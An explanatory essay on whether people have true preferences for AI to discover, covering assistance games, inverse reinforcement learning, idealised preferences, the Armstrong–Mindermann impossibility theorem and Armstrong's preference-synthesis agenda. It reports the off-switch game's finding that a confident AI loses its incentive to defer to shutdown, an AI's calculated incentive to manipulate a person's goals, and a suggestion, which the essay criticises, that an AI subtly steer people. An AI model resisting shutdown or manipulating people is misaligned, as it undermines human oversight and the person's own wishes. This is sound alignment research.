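# Is there a fact about what a person really wants for an AI to learn?

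## The case that a person has true preferences to discover

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. Many plans have a machine learn what a person wants from what they do, say, or would say after more thought, and then act on it. Such plans seem to need a fact about what the person wants. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, work as if a person has real but hidden preferences that evidence can reveal. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, holds that behaviour does not settle what a person's preferences are, and that somebody has to construct them using assumptions people choose.

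The disagreement matters in ordinary cases. Suppose an AI assistant does the shopping for someone who smokes a pack a day and says, most days, that they want to stop. If their smoking shows what they want, then they don't mean what they say about stopping, and the assistant should buy the cigarettes. If their words show what they want, the smoking is a repeated lapse that the assistant should help them end. Or perhaps they want both things and have never decided between them.

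In researchers' terms, a policy is a full description of what a person would do in every situation. A reward function represents what the person wants by giving numerical scores to states of the world and actions. The planner maps a person's reward function to their policy, and it contains all their rationality, biases and errors. A perfect planner would turn any reward function into the behaviour that scores highest on it. The smoker's planner may include the effects of habit and nicotine. A decomposition of the observed policy is a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

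Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Russell developed in 1998, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. It requires some assumption about how the person plans. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the usual assumption was that the person acts optimally, or nearly so.

### Preferences as a hidden quantity

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, criticizes the way engineers build AI to pursue an objective they write down. This works for chess but fails wherever nobody can write the objective down completely. He proposes that machines instead pursue our objectives, which he says are "in us, and not in the machines". He defines these objectives as preferences among lotteries over complete futures, meaning a ranking of whole ways the future could go and of gambles between them.

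Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* turns this into three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell means behaviour very broadly, including requests, commands and even inaction, so the smoker's complaints are evidence along with the cigarettes. He also avoids the word "values". In a passage reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, he explains that he wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, and that he has no wish to install a moral code.

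The assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is the mathematical form of the idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a game between a human and a robot who share one payoff, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the two players' actions, and θ is a parameter that encodes what the human wants. Only the human sees θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values and revises it as the human acts. Learning by the robot and teaching by the human both raise the shared payoff, so neither behavior has to be built in. The robot's uncertainty presupposes that θ already has a value when the game begins.

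Russell's slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), give a numerical example. A human values a paperclip at θ dollars and a staple at 1 − θ, and θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. The robot initially assigns equal probability to every θ between 0 and 1. The human moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. Then the robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A human working alone would make two staples, worth $1.02. But the robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, for a total of $46.92. If the human gives up two cents and makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. People who know that a machine is learning from them therefore have reason to act differently, and ordinary IRL misses this because it assumes that a person acts as if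 alone.

Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to ask before it acts. Quanta Magazine describes a robot, Robbie, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a human, Harriet. Robbie estimates that the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If every value in that range is equally likely and Robbie asks first, Harriet will accept in the 60% of cases where the room is good for her, with an average value of 30, and refuse in the rest. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average, compared with 10 for booking at once, because Harriet can turn down the bad bookings.

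The same reasoning applies to letting a human switch the machine off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, prove that a robot unsure whether its action is good or bad for a perfectly rational human always does better by leaving the decision to her. The incentive to defer shrinks as the robot grows more certain, and a robot that is certain what the human wants has no reason to defer unless she never makes mistakes. The incentive also shrinks as the human becomes more prone to error. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

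So the safety of the design depends on the machine's estimate of what people want. Rohin Shah, who summarised *Human Compatible* and the papers behind it, reports an objection from another alignment researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argues that once a machine has learned all it can, it will maximise its best estimate and so behave like a machine with a fixed objective. Shah answers that this does harm only if the estimate is wrong. That is fair, but it assumes that a right estimate exists.

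Russell does not assume that people are consistent. He points out that a machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed they were perfectly rational might conclude that they preferred to lose. He proposes modeling how people actually think, including their limited computing power and their habit of working within long-standing plans without reconsidering them. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he separates "what we do" from "what we prefer" and suggests that AI could help people notice the gap. His examples were climate change and farm animals, but the distinction applies equally to the smoker.

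Russell is more troubled by change over time. Newborns lack the preferences of adults, so experience must form preferences, and he asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. He also worries that a machine might quietly change people so that they want things that are easier to provide. According to Quanta Magazine, he suggests that machines learn our meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how much each should count. The ones he has in mind are about which ways of changing a person's preferences are acceptable. He treats all of this as a set of open research problems, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that a person has one stable set of preferences to discover.

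Recent work has made assistance games far more practical but has not resolved that doubt. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals where earlier studies had around ten. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke a misplaced block, the assistant often inferred the mistake and removed other blocks misplaced in the same way. This is good evidence that a machine can discover a goal a person has, but the researchers had assigned each house, so the players did not have to work out what they wanted.

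*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which the human's preference can change every round. Its algorithms let both players learn to earn, over many rounds, about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory holds. The guarantee requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins, but an assistant that helps someone for years will surely affect what they want. If preferences can depend on earlier rounds, the paper proves that there are fundamental limits on what any pair can learn.

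*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game and argues for allowing incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked.

### From tea to cigarettes

To learn from behaviour, a machine needs a rule that links choices to wants. A common one is noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with random errors. This is written P(a|R) ∝ exp(R(a)), meaning that the probability that a person with reward function R takes action a is proportional to the exponential of the action's score under R.

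Suppose an assistant considers two equally likely hypotheses about someone's taste in drinks. Under the first, tea scores 1 and coffee 0, and under the second the scores are reversed. The person picks tea with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%, if the first hypothesis is true, and 27% if the second is. So one choice of tea raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 73%, and each further choice of tea multiplies the odds by e. After three choices of tea, the odds are e³ to 1, roughly 20 to 1, and the assistant is 95% confident that the person prefers tea.

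This seems right for tea. Now suppose one hypothesis scores smoking 1 and abstaining 0, and the other does the reverse. After the person smokes ten cigarettes, half a day's supply, the odds are e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, in favor of the first hypothesis. The assistant is then 99.995% confident that the person wants to smoke, so it has very little reason left to ask.

What the person says helps less than one might hope. If "I want to stop" counts as one more noisy choice with the same scores, each statement cancels one cigarette, and this person smokes twenty a day. A modeller can of course give the words more weight, but must then decide how much, and counting cigarettes will not settle that. Assuming more error doesn't help either. The usual way is to divide the scores by a number β that grows with the person's unreliability, so that after n cigarettes the odds are e^(n/β) to 1. A larger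 β slows the climb and never turns it around. Random errors wash out over many choices, whereas addiction pushes the same way every time. (Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that the trouble is general and that no amount of behaviour removes it.)

Noisy rationality also describes people poorly even when their goal is known. Laidlaw and colleagues tested several models of human players in their building game. The one that approximated noisy rationality finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people had finished 25%. It also predicted their individual actions far worse than models that imitated recorded play. A blend of imitation and planning came close to people on both measures. Better planners are clearly possible, but the researchers could build this one because they knew which house each player was trying to build. In the smoker's case, the assistant is still trying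 to find out the goal. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already dropped the requirement that the human in an assistance game be rational. That allows for a more realistic planner but doesn't establish which one is right for a given person.

### What a person would want on reflection

One can also defend the idea of true preferences by defining them as idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want with better information, reasoning or reflection. On this view, true preferences are not simply inferred from how the person behaves.

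In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal of this kind for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished they were, and it would act where these extrapolations agree. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the basic idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A respects his decision but doesn't give him what he wanted.

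The smoker is a harder case than Fred because the warning is on the packet, so no simple fact is missing. The claim that the smoker really wants to quit has to depend mostly on the condition about being more like the person one wishes to be. A smoker who wishes to be a non-smoker easily meets that condition, but another may wish to be someone who enjoys life and doesn't fret about health, and the same person could have both wishes.

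Philosophers had developed similar theories earlier, often called full-information accounts. Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), holds that a person's good is what they would want themselves to pursue if they were fully and vividly informed about their situation and made no errors of reasoning. The informed self acts as an adviser and wants things on behalf of the actual self. Railton's best-known example, from *Moral Realism* (1986), is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and a better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. What the better-informed Lonnie would want depends on Lonnie's body and mind and can be true before anyone finds it out, which makes it about the best kind of fact available to someone who believes people have true preferences to discover.

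Full information accounts run into trouble when the choice is between whole ways of living. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that an adviser comparing lives must know what each is like from the inside, and that this is difficult for some lives. Part of what it is like to live in a closed religious community may be having no idea of the alternatives. The adviser could try the lives one after another, forgetting each before the next, but would then have to combine the memories, and there is more than one way to do that. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), added that what people take from information depends on their character and capacities. Someone able to absorb all of it would be a very different person, and it is not obvious why the original person should take their advice.

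The smoker could spend a year of reflection visiting a cancer ward, or in the company of cheerful old smokers who would do it all again. Each would vividly teach them something true, but the two years might well end in opposite verdicts. Saying that the ward better reveals what the smoker really wants, because health matters more, assumes an answer to the question that reflection was supposed to settle.

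In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies idealising at all. We trust a judgement of colour made in good light because the light helps us see a colour that is already there. If a person's good consists in what they would want on reflection, we can't justify reflection the same way, because there is no prior fact for it to help us see. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of anyone's wants could reply that reflection helps us track those facts. Russell could not give this reply, since he told 80,000 Hours that he does not think objective moral truth exists. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that there are many ways to idealise a person, and that asking the idealised self which is correct is circular, since we must first decide which idealised self to ask. He concludes that people may at some stage have to choose without a further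 fact to guide them.

The best reply drops the claim that every question about what a person wants has an answer. Yudkowsky's proposal already acts only where the extrapolations agree, and they would agree on a good deal by almost any route. After either the cancer ward or the cheerful smokers, our smoker would prefer the same pleasure without the lung disease and would not want to go through withdrawal for nothing. People also already have standards for choosing between routes, since hardly anyone would accept the results of being lied to or drugged. A procedure could begin from those standards and then let the person revise them. Yudkowsky suggested something similar on a mailing list in June 2004, when he wrote that humanity's extrapolated volition might choose to change the process that produced it.

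Keeping track of points of agreement seems very useful because it would let an assistant rule out many bad options for the smoker without knowing whether to buy the cigarettes.

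## Why behaviour alone cannot show what a person wants

An assistant that can't tell whether to buy the cigarettes could keep watching to see what the smoker does on holiday, after a frightening chest X-ray, or in a shop that has run out of their brand. But in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even an AI with perfect knowledge of a person's policy, meaning how they would act in every situation, could not work out their reward function without further assumptions.

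### Every reward function fits

The proof takes one line, and the paper calls it trivial. Any reward function forms a valid decomposition of the observed policy when paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. The policy therefore rules out no reward function.

Suppose a person who is offered cake or salad takes the cake. They may be rational and like cake, so that cake scores 1, salad scores −1, and their planner picks the option with the higher score. Or they may be anti-rational and like salad, so that the scores are reversed and their planner picks the option with the lower score. Both explanations predict that the person takes the cake. If an AI ordering this person's lunch believes the first explanation when the second is true, it orders cake, and the person gets −1 instead of 1. The regret, meaning the shortfall from the best available score,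 is 2, the largest possible here.

Any policy that a planner p produces from a reward function R can also be produced from −R. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so −p applied to −R does exactly what p does with R. A complete record of someone's life therefore fits R and −R equally well, even though they rank everything in opposite orders.

The AI could hedge by tossing a coin between cake and salad. Its expected score would then be 0 under either explanation, for a regret of 1, which is half the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that no amount of cleverness guarantees better than this. Whatever policy π the AI follows, there is some reward function for which

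max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R),

where the right-hand side is half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the AI cannot exclude the one that makes its own policy this bad.

Researchers had long known that behaviour can fit more than one reward function, but they had a milder ambiguity in mind. Some of it is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no choice, and some shrinks with more varied observation. If a person walks to the bakery every morning, they may want the bread or the walk, and a morning when the bakery is shut will probably reveal which. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses the term "feasible set" for the reward functions that still fit the evidence. New evidence can shrink this set but never enlarge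 it. For whatever ambiguity remains, the paper recommends the option that does least badly in the worst case. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains that some ambiguity remains even when a person satisfies noisy rationality exactly. Economists often remove it by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state.

All of this assumes the planner is known. If it isn't, shutting the bakery doesn't help, because "rational and wants bread" and "anti-rational and hates bread" also predict the same behaviour on the morning it is shut.

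### Why simplicity does not rescue the inference

Nobody seriously believes in anti-rational salad lovers, and a scientist would normally dismiss them with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Giving more weight to simpler hypotheses is enough to escape most impossibility results of this kind. It fails here because some of the simplest decompositions are useless. The paper gives three "degenerate" ones:

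| Planner | Reward function | What an AI would conclude about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to them, so any outcome will do |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the person does anyway, 0 for anything else | They already live perfectly, at twenty cigarettes a day |
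| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the person does anyway, 0 for anything else | Everything they do is a mistake, including eating |

Applying a decomposition's planner to its reward function yields the policy in one short step, so the shortest program for the policy can be at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any decomposition. Each of the three degenerate decompositions is just the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three must be close to the minimum complexity. Similarly, turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only a couple of minus signs, so a person's reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Measures that also count a program's running time don't remove the problem.

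The proof requires a reasonable programming language, meaning one in which operations such as "take the maximum" and "reverse the sign" are short. Someone could rig a language to encode the sensible decomposition as a single 0, but they would have to know it first.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible decomposition, the one that matches human judgements about preferences and mistakes, is more complex than the degenerate ones. One argument for this is that a sensible decomposition must specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is irrational also differ between cultures, between individuals and within one person over time, so a decomposition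 contains information about whoever made it. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple method without finding one.

The argument depends heavily on the conjecture. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of program, so a degenerate decomposition only twenty bits longer than the sensible one would be about a million times less likely. If the sensible decomposition is the simplest, the prior could therefore still strongly favour it over degenerate ones that are close to the minimum length.

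### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts about AI, argued that a search for the simplest decomposition might find the sensible one first. The degenerate decompositions are built from the policy, and the shortest way to specify the policy may be to write down what the person wants and how they plan, and then apply the planning method to the wants. He added that the arguments for the conjecture mostly show that the sensible decomposition is complex, but they need to show that it is more complex than the simplest way of generating the policy.

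He also thought the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but one could instead propose empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. This explanation would be nearly as simple as the true one, and it would be useless for questions about what might have been. It would give the same history even if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. Few people would give up Occam's razor in physics for this reason.

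Armstrong's first answer compared how much information the decompositions contain. From a sensible decomposition, one can calculate how far each of the person's choices falls short of the best one, and these shortfalls form a complicated list of biases. From a degenerate decomposition, the shortfall is zero everywhere or the same at every step. The sensible decomposition therefore contains both the policy and the biases, so it must be more complex than the policy alone unless there is a simple way to compute the biases from the policy. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the point in dispute. Armstrong granted that a simple way might exist but took the failure to find one as evidence that it doesn't.

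His other answer was that the comparison with physics fails. Physicists want to predict what happens, including what would happen under conditions they could set up, and with unlimited data they could do this completely. The equivalent for a person is knowing their whole policy, which is already given in the theorem. Dividing the policy into wants and mistakes is a further step, and Armstrong holds that this decomposition is "not a natural fact about the world". He sees it as a stance we take towards people to predict or help them.

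This second answer is stronger. The shortest description of a person's behaviour would be decent evidence about their reward function if the brain contained one as a distinct working part. Otherwise, a shorter description may be more convenient without being more correct. Kokotajlo himself suspects that Occam's razor is ultimately insufficient, and he doubts that the simplest account of a person would divide neatly into a planner and a reward function.

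Simplicity still has some influence on ordinary judgements, as another of his examples shows. Someone says they care about the poor, but they give little, do it conspicuously and choose ineffective charities. We could explain away each of these facts separately, but most of us would conclude that they want to look generous, largely because that explanation is simpler.

### What people say about themselves

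A later objection was that people's statements are also evidence of what they want. Someone who says "if I were more rational, I'd be exercising right now" has told us that they want to exercise and that not exercising is a mistake. The degenerate decompositions seem not to account for this.

But a policy covers what a person would say as well as what they would do, so any decomposition that fits the policy already predicts their words. Our anti-rational salad lover tells everyone how much they love cake, because that is the worst thing they could say. To learn anything from the statement, an AI has to assume that the speaker is sincere and knows their own mind. Armstrong gave essentially this reply. Shah considered a similar assumption in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, after someone proposed learning only from what people say about how they want their lives to go.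 He thought this was a better model of human error than most, but it was still an assumption that somebody had to build in, and it could be wrong because people can be mistaken about how they want to live.

The theorem stands, but it is easy to overstate. People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake that observation alone cannot supply. Even a very weak assumption, such as that people are better than chance at getting what they want, rules out absurd cases like the salad lover. The smoker is much harder, because "wants to smoke, and does" and "wants to stop, but is addicted" both describe someone who manages most of their life competently. Choosing between them takes a stronger assumption, and people disagree about which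 one to make.

### Building the assumptions in

One approach is to write particular biases into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and models two ways people go wrong. They can have false beliefs, and they can discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the bias. If k = 1 and the delay is measured in days, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 after 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 after 30 days feels like $3.23, so a month ahead the person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

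In the main example in "Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents", an agent called Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and ends up eating there. A model with hyperbolic discounting can infer that she preferred the cafe and failed to foresee the temptation. For an agent who chose donuts twice and the cafe once, this model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, while a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts. Human judgments were similar to the first model's. People rated giving in to temptation the most plausible of the explanations they were offered for a detour like Alice's, but they had already seen her choose the cafe on earlier occasions.

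We would want this sort of inference for the smoker, and it can override a simple count of choices. But the researchers decided in advance that steep discounting belongs in the planner. Someone else could put it in the reward function and say that Alice values the present moment very highly. The human judges' agreement is good evidence that people share the researchers' assumption, but it can't show that it is true.

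When an AI infers what a person wants, assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still misses it, having underestimated the work. An AI that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and might delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

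A correctly modelled bias can even make it easier to infer what a person wants. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell from their path which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer the preference.

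Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead of listing them. They trained a neural network to act as the planner and assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That alone doesn't rule out the negated decomposition, so they added one of two further assumptions: that the person is close to optimal, or that the AI already knows the true rewards for some of the tasks. They tested the method on simulated agents that moved around small grids and had five kinds of bias. Without either extra assumption, the inferred rewards were useless, and acting on them earned about zero on average. With one, the method did somewhat better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's inaccuracy as a planner caused a loss far larger than this gain. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said he was surprised that knowing half of the rewards helped only slightly more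 than assuming near-optimality.

The same interview accidentally illustrates the problem. Shah gave the example of a person eating cake, and suggested that an AI should attribute this to a short-term bias rather than conclude that the person doesn't care about their health. Filan objected that someone can care about living a long time and still eat some cake. They agreed about what the person does, but not about whether it shows a bias.

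*Supervised Reward Inference*, a more recent method, does not use an explicit planner. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. They prove that with enough data and a sufficiently capable network, the method does as well as the behaviour allows, provided that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. In one test, a simulated robot arm only reached towards a target and never picked anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance when the task was to pick up an object and move it to the target, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the arm made no progress. On the grids that Shah and colleagues had used, Supervised Reward Inference came close to a perfect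 score for every kind of bias.

These results suggest that learning biases is feasible when somebody can supply the right answers. Schwarzer and colleagues could supply them because they had set the rewards in a simulator, and they name estimating rewards from other signals as an open problem. For the smoker, we would need many other smokers labelled with what they really want, and whoever labelled them would have to decide which were addicted against their will. Armstrong makes a similar point about a company that trains a network to filter out clickbait. Clickbait is roughly what people click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see, so the programmers make a judgement about preferences each time they label a post. He thinks it is fine for them to rely on their own judgement, since people's assumptions are so alike, as long as they realise they are doing it.

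### Doing better than the person

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had described a similar difficulty without the theorem. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find, from this table, any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and he considers it far from solved.

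Christiano's main point is that in most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an AI copy that person, mistakes included. To do better, the AI needs to know which parts of the behaviour to ignore. This makes the model of human error "the main affair", and predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't show what that model should be. Christiano accepts that crude error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that the question would turn out to be badly defined if we had a mature science of the mind.

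Shah uses "ambitious value learning" to mean inferring a utility function from human behaviour and having an AI maximise it, to do better for people than they could do for themselves. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* he called this plan difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for". He also said that if different experiences would have given someone different values, that is a very good reason to think the search for their true utility function is doomed, whatever the method.

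He told Filan more bluntly that he was fairly confident learning a reward function from behaviour alone and optimising it perfectly would not work. He hoped for an assistant that stays unsure of people's preferences, as Russell's does, and uses many sources. If someone asked it to design a city, it would read about urban planning, survey the future residents and keep checking its plans with the person in charge. Watching people do the task would be only a small part of its work. Such an assistant would ask the smoker before buying another pack, but it would still have to judge how far to believe the answer.

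## Armstrong's proposal to construct a person's preferences

The theorem applies to an AI that knows only how a person would act and speak. An AI that could also see how the person thinks might learn more. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this in an appendix with a hand of poker.

Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. This gives her three kings and two tens, so Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is just one of the 990 pairs he might have. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold, or she can call, in which case the better hand takes the money. She calls. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. The two reward functions are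 exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

The appendix gives a short program for each Alice. The first program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The second estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice was playing. We could also watch a real Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but drawing a conclusion from her play would again require normative assumptions. Even reading the program helps only if the variable called "P_win" really holds her estimate of winning, and brains don't have labelled variables.

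### From partial preferences to a utility function

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for constructing a person's preferences, and he discussed it that September in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*. He put the chance that this approach would lead to safe AI at 10% or more, and the chance that some of its ideas would help other methods at 95%.

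The procedure begins with partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in their mental model between situations that differ in one respect. For example, someone may wish they were rich instead of poor, or prefer not to walk down an alley where they might meet a mugger. Each comparison is weighted by how strongly the person feels it. Our smoker might prefer a cigarette after dinner to no cigarette, and also prefer healthy lungs to diseased ones. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption that no fact about the world requires. The theorem doesn't rule this definition out, because two people who behave identically can still think differently, as the two Alices do.

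Next, the AI must work out what the person's thoughts refer to, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong treats this as a matter of prediction. A pattern in the brain that rises and falls with the person's wealth probably stands for being rich. It may track respect or owning a large house just as well, since these tend to go together, but he thinks such differences matter little in ordinary life. He warns against picking contrived patterns that happen to match the world.

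At any moment a person has very few comparisons in mind, so the AI needs to know how they would answer questions. Armstrong recognises that a question can create a preference where none existed. He therefore relies on "one-step hypotheticals", which ask the person to imagine something, such as being in space with their family. The answer should come from a single mental picture, since a long story or chain of reasoning could sway them. There would be millions of comparisons, and nobody would ever observe most of them, so the AI would have to estimate them.

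An AI that earns reward for satisfying the answers also has a reason to ask leading questions. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can make a person pursue a new goal of the AI's choosing. Let ε be the probability, in the AI's estimation, that the new goal is what the person would then really want. Manipulating them is worth

ε · V(new) + (1 − ε) · V(old),

where V(new) is how well the changed person does by the new goal and V(old) is how well they do by their original one. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that ε is only 1%, but the new goal is so easy to satisfy that V(new) is 1,000, while V(old) drops from 10 to 5. Manipulation is then worth 14.95, compared with 10 for leaving the person alone. Armstrong believes that designers can remove this incentive, and the rest of his procedure depends on it.

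The AI would then group similar comparisons and extend them to every possible world. A fear of muggers might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. A taste for "natural" products is harder to extend, so the AI would use what the person associates with the word, such as being healthy, traditional or non-polluting. Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, because people know little about them. He would also correct for false beliefs. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person because they expect the relationship to make them happy and respected. If it would do neither, the AI would keep their wishes for happiness and respect but steer them away from the relationship.

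The AI then puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up. Armstrong expects contradictory preferences to produce a compromise. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies might do charity work and play aggressive online games. Meta-preferences adjust the weights, as when a wish to be more generous strengthens a person's generous preferences. Each meta-preference can refer only to preferences below it, so none can increase its own weight. A vague meta-preference need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. Some meta-preferences concern the procedure itself, as when a philosopher wants higher-order preferences to count for more.

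Preferences that refer to themselves remain an unsolved problem. In one very common case, people tend to reject values simply because someone has imposed them, so they may well answer "no!" when an AI tells them what they really prefer. Armstrong suggests involving the person in the construction. He adds that if the result seems pretty safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person towards it. One reader replied that people who found out would trust the AI less. That seems right, and the suggestion is also hard to reconcile with a procedure designed to avoid influencing people with its questions.

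### Why Armstrong calls it construction

The end product is a utility function for one person at one time, or over a short period. Armstrong knows that human preferences look very little like a utility function. He wants one because it is more likely than a looser set of preferences to stay stable in an AI that can modify itself, and because it is easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another.

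He is also explicit that the AI constructs this function rather than discovering it. Some moral realists think there is a single correct function, but Armstrong objects that none of their theories gives an effective method for finding it, and he thinks it would be highly dangerous to assume that such a function exists. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes an AI that makes this assumption and might use cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to infer an "objectively true" human utility function. The paper warns of engineering risks on both sides of the question.

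Armstrong's function also differs from idealised preferences. It includes a wish to be wiser or kinder only to the extent that the person has one. A bigot's function will be bigoted, though the procedure should remove or qualify bigotry that rests on a false belief about some group. Cruelty that doesn't rest on a false belief stays in. This is consistent, but it leaves much of the ethics to the later stage of combining different people's functions. Armstrong doesn't work out that stage, though he suggests first removing wishes for others to do badly.

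### A slice of cake

An invented example shows how the rule for meta-preferences can change the result. Suppose someone's wish for a slice of cake has weight 3, their wish to be healthy has weight 2, and they can't satisfy both. They eat the cake. Now suppose they also wish they cared more about their health. If this meta-preference doubles the weight of health to 4, they leave the cake, but if it multiplies the weight by only 1.25, to 2.5, they still eat it. They leave the cake whenever the multiplier is above 1.5.

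Suppose a person's meta-preference about health has a weight of 1. One designer multiplies the weight of health by 1 + 1, while another multiplies it by 1 + ¼. The person is the same in both cases, so even a perfect brain scan wouldn't show which designer is right. The person may have an opinion about how much their meta-preferences should count, but the designers would then need a rule for counting that opinion. For this reason, Armstrong's procedure starts from a default rule, which somebody has to choose.

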